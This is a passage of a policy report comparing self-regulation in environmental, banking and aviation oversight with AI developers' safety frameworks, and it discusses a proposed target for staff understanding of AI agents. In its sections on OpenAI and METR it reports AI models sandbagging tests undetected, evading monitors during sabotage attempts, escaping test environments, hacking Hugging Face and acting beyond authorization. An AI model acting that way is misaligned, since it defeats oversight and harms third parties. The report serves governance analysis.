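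A law can make a company promise to inspect itself, but the company may not carry out the inspections. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of the plants that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance.

Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can use a firm's existing willingness to comply, but cannot replace inspection and deterrence.

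The finding about threats is a problem for enforced self-regulation, under which every firm faces a threat from the start. But the finding about inspection supports Braithwaite's view that government inspectors must keep checking the firm's own compliance staff. The study observed plants rather than assigning them to different treatment, so some of the plants that volunteered may simply have been better run.

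*An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) compared punishment and self-regulation. Two groups of business managers read short invented scenarios about two types of environmental offence and indicated whether they would take part. The researchers varied the details of the scenarios to see which ones changed the managers' answers.

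Managers were deterred most by a credible legal penalty and by the prospect that people who mattered to them inside the company would find out. The second worked especially well when discovery was likely and the consequences serious. A regulator can therefore combine punishment with self-regulation, since an internal compliance group makes discovery by colleagues more likely and the law adds the penalty. The weakness of this evidence is that managers may not act as they say they would, particularly when a real bonus or deadline is involved.

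Research on actual enforcement is more mixed. Simpson and colleagues cite a study in which Coast Guard inspections reduced oil spills, and the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. They also cite an earlier study by Simpson and others that found little evidence that Clean Water Act enforcement stopped companies from reoffending. If the Coast Guard result carries over to AI, giving California's officials the power to inspect developers could achieve more than raising the state's fines.

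### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking is the closest parallel to a developer that measures its own staff's understanding. Banks lend mostly other people's money, so regulators make them fund part of each loan with money from shareholders, known as capital. If borrowers fail to repay, shareholders lose money before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators would like, because they can then lend more with the same shareholders' money.

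The Basel agreements are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. The first, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories with a fixed requirement for each. A bank could therefore earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a category without having to hold any more capital. The second agreement, introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan:

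required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

Under the traditional method, an unsecured loan to a company without an outside credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €1 million requires €80,000 of capital. Under the model-based method, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula set by regulators converts that estimate into a risk weight. If the bank estimates 0.38%, the risk weight is about 65% and the bank needs about €52,000 of capital. If it estimates 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and it needs about €61,000. The more optimistic estimate reduces the capital required for the same loan by about €9,000.

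The approval process was at least as demanding as anything Braithwaite proposed. A German bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the model and delayed approval until they were satisfied. After that, the bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year and could not change it without permission. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans.

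### Predicted and actual defaults

Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, which created a natural experiment. For several years, a bank's risk estimates determined how much capital it had to hold against some of its loans but not others, though it had to report a default probability for both groups. If banks were simply bad at forecasting, the two sets of estimates should have been wrong in much the same way.

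Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with what happened to loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. The figures below are averages for the 45 banks.

| Year | Estimate affected capital: predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Estimate did not affect capital: predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
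| 2010 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2012 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Banks predicted too few defaults every year on loans where the estimate affected their capital requirements, and slightly too many on loans where it did not. The financial crisis cannot easily explain the difference, because both sets of loans went through it.

The two sets might still have included different kinds of borrower, so the researchers also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the coming year, but only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement. Those estimates were 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's.

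The researchers divided the loans that banks had assessed with their own models into four equal groups by predicted risk. The gap was widest among the loans that banks described as very safe.

| Group, by predicted risk | Actual defaults compared with predicted | Capital per €100 lent, using predictions | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Almost 10 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
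| Second | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The gaps between predicted and actual defaults fit the banks' incentives better than they fit honest, random errors. The regulators' formula is steepest at the bottom, so a small reduction in the estimated risk saved the most capital on the loans that already looked safest. Random errors would also produce some gap in the lowest group, because that group collects the loans whose risk the models happened to underestimate. But random errors should then have made the highest group look riskier than it was, and defaults exceeded predictions there too.

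Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

### Whether the banks knew

Interest rates suggest that banks understated the risk of loans they assessed with their own models. They charged an average of 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on others, even though they reported lower risk for the loans with the higher rates. The difference persisted in comparisons of loans to the same company in the same year. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

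Banks with less spare capital also reported lower risk for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did, as did banks that depended more on lending for income. Larger banks reported somewhat higher risk than smaller ones, possibly because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

None of this required anyone to tamper with an approved model. By 2010, the banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform had underpredicted defaults by about one percentage point more than their estimates for loans made in the year before it. The banks did not suddenly lower the estimates on existing loans when those loans moved to the new method, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. The researchers suggest that lending staff may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's management, an omission that is hard to detect and isn't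 obviously a lie.

The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. Supervisors had apparently selected models reasonably well, but a model that ranks borrowers correctly can still underestimate every borrower's risk of default.

Behn and colleagues consider several innocent explanations. A bank whose model underestimates a company's risk will offer that company cheaper credit and win its business, so new loans would tend to carry low risk estimates even if nobody intended it. This could account for part of the error, but not for the higher interest rates. Strict rules might also have stopped banks from correcting their models, but then banks with more freedom should have done better. Instead, the mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse under a version of the method that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

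The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud or claim that the reform did more harm than good overall. The reform may have directed credit to better uses. But it also favoured large banks, which could afford to build the models and then expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. A demanding system of self-set targets could give large AI developers a similar advantage over small ones.

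### Why supervisors missed it

Supervisors had to check hundreds of models and examined each one separately, without seeing the interest rates. Checking models separately made errors harder to detect. Across the whole period, banks using their own models predicted defaults on 1.76% of loans, and 2.59% defaulted. In a group of 500 loans, a supervisor would expect about 9 defaults and see about 13. If defaults are independent, there would be at least 13 about one time in nine even if the model were accurate, so the supervisor could not confidently reject it. In a group of 50,000 loans, the supervisor would expect 880 defaults and see about 1,295, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

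The error became obvious only when researchers pooled data from all the banks. An AI regulator would be much worse off than the bank supervisors, because the trial that Bodkin and colleagues propose would produce only 22 examinations. The regulator would also have no equivalent of loan defaults, which eventually show whether the original estimate was too low.

Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors would have solved the problem by building the models themselves, because banks would still change their behaviour to suit whatever model determined their capital. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. International regulators moved in that direction in 2017, when they agreed on minimum values for banks' risk estimates and a limit on how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. Banks kept their models, but the limit applies even if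 those models understate risk. The European Central Bank also began a review involving more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the US government has gone further and let a manufacturer's employees do part of the regulator's job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain staff paid by Boeing to check, on the agency's behalf, that a new aircraft meets federal requirements.

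The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance.

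The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had evidence against this assumption years earlier. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

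These employees were much like the compliance director in Braithwaite's model, who could be prosecuted for staying silent. The same threat might have helped here. But an employee must first recognise that a result matters enough to report, and colleagues under the same deadline may all persuade themselves that it does not.

The assumption about reaction times affected how dangerous a failure was judged to be, and therefore how much protection the design seemed to need. It was also an assumption about human oversight, since the safety of the automatic system depended on a person quickly understanding what it was doing. A developer that expects a researcher to notice when an agent goes wrong is making a similar assumption, and could test it as Boeing did, by creating the fault and timing the response.

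A single disaster cannot show that delegation usually fails. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying became extremely safe during that time. But airlines, pilots and accident investigators constantly check aircraft in service, and any crash leads to a public investigation. AI research inside a company has far fewer independent observers.

### Australian energy and the missing regulator

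Fiona Simon and Coglianese disagree mostly about what to call the failure in Australian energy markets. Simon saw meta-regulation fail, while Coglianese saw regulators abdicate, so that meta-regulation was never really tried. The distinction makes little difference to a customer whose energy company ignored its duties. But a legislature choosing a regulatory design needs to know how often regulators who are supposed to push firms fail to do so, and one case can't show that. The legislature can at least give officials the power to reject weak rules, because without it even an energetic regulator has little leverage.

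### Choosing the method and choosing the yardstick

Chemical plants decided how to reduce pollution, and mining companies decided how to hold up a mine's roof. They often knew more than officials did about what would work, and an outsider could still see whether the roof held. A bank, however, produced the number that determined its own obligation. It could satisfy the regulator by lending more carefully, but it was cheaper to describe the same loans more favourably.

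A target for human understanding could let developers choose how to meet it, or how to measure whether they have met it. There is a strong case for letting developers decide how their staff keep up with AI agents. Measuring success involves deciding which work auditors sample, what they ask and which answers are good enough.

The division between these cases isn't exact. Plants reported their own toxic releases, and some may have done so inaccurately. Bank supervisors wrote the formula and approved every model, so the banks never fully controlled the measure. But they did control the inputs, which was enough to skew the results. An AI regulator that set the exam questions but let the developer choose which staff took the exam, or which records the examiners read, could have the same problem.

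The banking evidence also suggests where to look for distortion. Banks understated risk most where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. If a developer must delay a release when fewer than 80% of its teams pass, the pressure on examiners will be strongest when the result is close to 80%. A regulator should be suspicious of a developer whose results are repeatedly just above 80%.

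### Which conditions AI developers meet

These cases are too few and too different to prove a general rule, and the evidence on them is uneven. But several conditions recur in the more successful ones.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | AI developers and staff understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders define and can observe the result | Pounds of toxic chemicals; injuries in mines | No accepted measure yet |
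| A minimum applies whatever the firm's own rules say | Mining companies had to match existing protection; bank regulators added floors after 2017 | None in current law |
| The firm gains something from real improvement | Using less of a chemical can save money | Partly, since errors in research are costly, but checking slows releases |
| The firm gains little from a flattering measurement | Banks gained a great deal, and understated risk | Does not hold if good results permit faster releases |
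| Regulators inspect often | Closely watched plants kept more of their promises | Weak in American states; stronger powers in the EU |
| Someone can compare firms using the same test | Researchers exposed the banks' errors by pooling data | Possible, but no common test exists |

Developers meet the third condition best. A flaw that nobody understands can ruin an expensive training run, so a company has its own reasons to want competent staff. That interest is probably weaker than the public would want, because the company loses money if a model performs badly, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

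The conditions about minimum standards, inspection and comparison depend largely on legislators. The bank case suggests a way to make comparison work. Researchers could expose the banks because two banks had judged the same borrower, one with a reason to be optimistic and one without. A regulator could arrange a similar comparison by having examiners with no tie to the developer question a sample of the teams that the developer's chosen auditor had passed. If the examiners regularly failed those teams, the regulator would have grounds to act even without knowing the correct pass mark.

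A regulator could also ask about internal decisions that depend on the company's private judgement of risk, as banks' interest rates do. For example, a developer may quietly require extra review of one team's work while reporting that every team understands its work equally well. Companies might change those decisions once they knew a regulator was looking, but extra review is valuable, and dropping it to improve the paperwork would carry a risk for the company.

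Short and Toffel's result on firms with poor compliance records adds another condition, a history of keeping the rules, which no statute can supply. A developer's past record should therefore affect how much freedom a regulator gives it to set its own target.

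## Whether developers keep the rules they write

In the little more than three years since the first safety frameworks were published, developers appear to have broken some of their own rules and have loosened others, but they have also held back valuable models. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this record, because most of the known allegations come from one watchdog group that looks for breaches, the Midas Project, and the news rarely covers rules that companies keep.

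### Early promises

Elon Musk's xAI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company produced a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late. The August version included an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

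Because the limit was a number, anyone who looked could see the problem, but xAI could still decide which models it covered. A single score just inside the limit may be chance, but a run of them would be hard to explain as chance.

Google's case is harder to judge. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations for any update with a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later said Google had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on it. Google may have done every test it promised, but outsiders could not be sure which model Deep Think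 was using.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. Vague commitments are hard to break, so a company's record of keeping them is less impressive.

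There is also evidence that developers follow their frameworks even when doing so is burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

### What OpenAI meant by its own rule

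In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, but concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model did not have it.

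Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the rule did not seem ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Instead, the company explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency that approved the rule could have settled its meaning beforehand. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

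### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its official framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too.

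The Midas Project then checked OpenAI's next major releases. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not assign a tier in any of the four categories in its safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. A court could fine the company up to $3 million for three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It published assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.

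The allegation is weaker than it first sounds, because OpenAI never explicitly promises in the *Frontier Governance Framework* to publish each model's tier. It promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model. Its lawyers could argue that staff assigned the tiers internally and that the safety reports contained enough detail.

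For cyber offence, the omission hardly matters, because the top tier is almost identical to the "Critical" rating that OpenAI publicly gave Astra. It matters more for loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no assessment, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while attempting sabotage. The second loss-of-control tier describes an expert-level model that can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but it did not name a tier, which left readers to work out whether Astra had reached the second one.

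The two documents also differ in what they require.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | Official framework under SB 53 |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Response at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment unless further measures make the risk acceptable |
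| Loss of control | No separate assessment, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Published result for GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | No tiers |

The direct promise to halt development therefore appears only in the voluntary document. The legal document says that a model "may be approved" for continued development if its remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI could withhold approval, but an explicit promise to halt would be much easier for a prosecutor to use.

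### Whether OpenAI halted

The promise to halt became important after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the hack might not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models had reached that level and promised a technical report.

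In August OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later. In the meantime, according to the system card, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, which included encrypting the model and monitoring that could alert staff to stop a task.

OpenAI can argue that this satisfied its promise, because it had to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anyone who took "halt further development" to mean that all work on the model would stop might feel misled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework in August as Astra neared the threshold. A company should revise its rules after a serious accident, but no outside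 body had to agree that the new rules were at least as strict.

Even so, the safeguards were expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" to Fortune (2026). This expense suggests that OpenAI did not adopt the safeguards only for appearances.

### California's response

California announced a formal investigation of the hack in September. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November under its Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law rather than SB 53. The suit centres on the hack, so it may not settle whether OpenAI had to publish risk tiers.

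The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports.

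If the state wins, a developer could face legal consequences for safety promises that no AI law requires, because a court could treat those promises as deceptive statements to the public. That would make it riskier to keep ambitious promises in a voluntary document and modest ones in the legal framework. The fixed penalties are small. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 incidents would total $400,000 if a court counted each as one violation by both defendants. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

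The complaint is also relevant to staff understanding. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. If staff missed the signs, they did not understand what their agents were doing, and a target for understanding might have helped. If they saw the signs and carried on, the company needed someone with the authority to stop the tests.

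OpenAI and SpaceXAI have both been accused of breaking California's law. The Midas Project has argued that SpaceXAI may have done so with its transparency reporting for Grok 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the strictest framework of any frontier developer. It committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

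Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that applies to any self-set threshold. Finding that a model had crossed it could force a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

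Karnofsky makes a serious argument that a weaker promise could produce more honest assessments, because the people running the tests have less reason to avoid finding a bad result if it no longer forces a pause. Gallagher concludes instead that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that every developer should face the same minimum standard. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

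Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its main policy. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed it.

Anthropic has made new commitments since then, so its record does not run in only one direction.

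| Commitment | What changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic can still choose to pause |
| Detailed safeguards | Kept out of the document written for SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risk tiers under SB 53 | Added shortly before January 2026 | Legally binding, but with no binding safeguards attached |
| Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Voluntary |
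| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Announced in November 2026 | Voluntary experiment |

The two loosest entries matter most for enforcement. California can penalise Anthropic for ignoring the compliance framework, but the company commits to little in that document. It can withdraw all the commitments that would slow it down.

### Models that developers held back

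In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that tests had also found more deception. OpenAI gave up a finished product while racing its competitors, which is hard to dismiss as cosmetic compliance. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but outsiders can't judge whether that model met the same standard without knowing what standard OpenAI applied to each.

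KQED reports that OpenAI also paused work on an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

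The delay counts against the prediction that a company freed from a promise to pause would never pause. It also shows the limits of a voluntary pause, because Anthropic chose the length and the exceptions itself and could shorten the delay if a rival pulled ahead. Each company held back a model for reasons its leaders found convincing, and the same leaders would decide what to do next time.

### What METR could find out

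Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Outsiders could not have tested this claim properly using published documents alone, so METR's October review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, is useful evidence of what a reviewer with more access can establish.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. This matters because models will lose that limitation as they improve. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

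METR's access therefore let it learn something ordinary readers could not and reach the company's conclusion for different reasons. METR still could not settle the question and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Its reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research likewise showed that the evidence was thin but did not settle whether the models had crossed the company's threshold.

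A reviewer may find it easier to show that a developer has weak evidence for a claim about staff understanding than to show that the claim is false. If a developer claimed that its researchers understood their agents' work, a reviewer could discover that the claim rested on a questionnaire, but would need to question the researchers to learn whether they understood the work.

### What this suggests for a target on understanding

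A developer would probably treat a target for staff understanding as it has treated its other promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their fuller commitments in a voluntary policy and write a separate document to comply with the law. Unless a regulator could reject a weak target, any pass mark would probably end up in the voluntary policy, and the legal document might promise only "appropriate" understanding.

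Developers would also have to decide what to do when the evidence was unclear. Human understanding, like long-range autonomy, matters a great deal and has no definitive test. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used indirect tests and its own experts to resolve the doubt in favour of release. In the biological weapons cases, developers treated doubt as a reason for more protection. A law could require this caution by treating a team that auditors cannot assess as if it had failed, as Bodkin and colleagues propose.

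Karnofsky's account suggests that examiners would face more pressure the more a failed examination would set the developer back. If a failure could delay a major model by two months, employees grading their colleagues would find it very hard to fail them. This is a strong reason to have people the developer does not employ do the grading. Removing the delay would also relieve the pressure, but then the developer could release the model without fixing the gap the examination found.

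The held-back models are weaker evidence for this purpose. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misbehaved, which customers might have noticed. A model can behave well in every test even though nobody at the company can explain how agents built part of its training system, and no developer is publicly known to have delayed a model for that reason. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closer because it slows the company's own research rather than a product, but it does not require anyone to understand anything before it ends.

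In the dispute over risk tiers, the Midas Project could spot the missing tiers without any access to OpenAI, but OpenAI can contest the allegation because it promised only "details". A target for understanding should therefore name the exact figures that a developer must publish with each release, such as how many pieces of work auditors examined and how many teams failed. A watchdog could then see if a figure was missing, although only someone with access could tell whether the published figures were true.

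## Whether adequate understanding can be defined and checked

If an examination did not measure understanding, a developer could publish accurate results every quarter and still reveal very little. Perhaps, then, nobody should set a target. Hardly anyone has argued this directly, because the proposals are so new, but several arguments from related debates give it some support.

### The case against any target

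Nobody can fully explain how a trained model produces its behaviour, so a target that staff could meet cannot include such an explanation. A sceptic can object that the worst danger lies in the part left out. Bodkin and colleagues accept the limit but point out that flaws in research code can end up in a trained model, where developers may be unable to detect them and can remove them only by retraining. Understanding the code is therefore useful even to people who cannot explain the model.

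A second argument comes from the history of programming. Programmers once wrote in languages close to machine code. Compilers now translate more readable languages into machine code, and hardly anyone checks the translation. The app developer Steve Troughton-Smith, quoted in *Read the code* (2026), expects people to stop reviewing AI-written code in the same way. Chan and colleagues mention a similar analogy, in which higher-level languages let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes that people review specifications, plans and acceptance tests instead of code.

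*Read the code* replies that compilers are deterministic, so a programmer can rely on the output. An agent may write different programs from the same request, and a request in plain English leaves many details open. In Bodkin and colleagues' invented case of the team that failed its audit, the leader described the design correctly, but the code treated unfinished runs differently from the design. An acceptance test would have caught this only if somebody had thought to write one for unfinished runs. ezyang (2025) adds that language models have to rediscover a system each time they run, so the team has to maintain the shared idea of what the system should do.

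AI reviewers may still come to find more faults than people do, but somebody would have to know when they fail. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. A sensible target would let staff rely on an AI reviewer that had proved reliable at finding planted faults, but require them to understand its weaknesses.

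Other critics would regulate something easier to count. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power for running existing models. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into applications or safety work.

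A regulator can measure computing power without judging anyone's knowledge. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and doubts that caps on computing power would be enough on their own. A cap also doesn't show whether staff understand the research that continues under it. Penalties for bad results have a different weakness, because they are imposed only after the harm, and the most important harm to prevent is a catastrophe.

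### What researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. They did not ask about targets for human understanding, but a target that halts a release if missed works much like a red line.

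The researchers disagreed about precise thresholds. Some thought that such thresholds gradually become a poorer measure of the danger they represent. One called verification "a nightmare", and another warned that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or too late to help. A former researcher at a frontier company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

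The worry about precision applies fully to human understanding, because a developer could complete 22 examinations a quarter without having anyone who could spot sabotage. The worry about timing applies less, because officials can set a target for understanding without predicting which ability will be dangerous, as they must for a capability threshold. The target requires staff to keep up with whatever their agents are doing.

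Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. This fits a law under which examination results are published before a pass mark is set. The interviews are weak evidence of wider opinion because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they spoke before automation rose steeply in 2026. The counts also depend on how answers are classified. Field and colleagues say that 20 of the 25 saw automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, while Bodkin and colleagues count 14 from a chart in the same paper.

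### What experiments have measured

Researchers have measured understanding of code in small experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored about four points lower on average, out of 27, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had encountered and fixed more errors. More than half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience, so the harm isn't confined to beginners. Researchers who know their own systems well may be harmed less.

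Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the work averaged 39%. Two who also had the AI write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so better programmers may have asked more questions. But all six had the AI write their code, so a count of AI-written lines would not have distinguished the two groups.

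Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people on their own code, which is closer to the situation at an AI developer. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for playing a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited the code directly, while others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. An AI model then wrote questions about each student's code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

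The students who used agents built more accurate websites but understood them much less. How well a website worked was almost unrelated to how well its maker understood it. When the students later had to extend their sites without agents, the agent group did slightly better, but it did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code it had started from.

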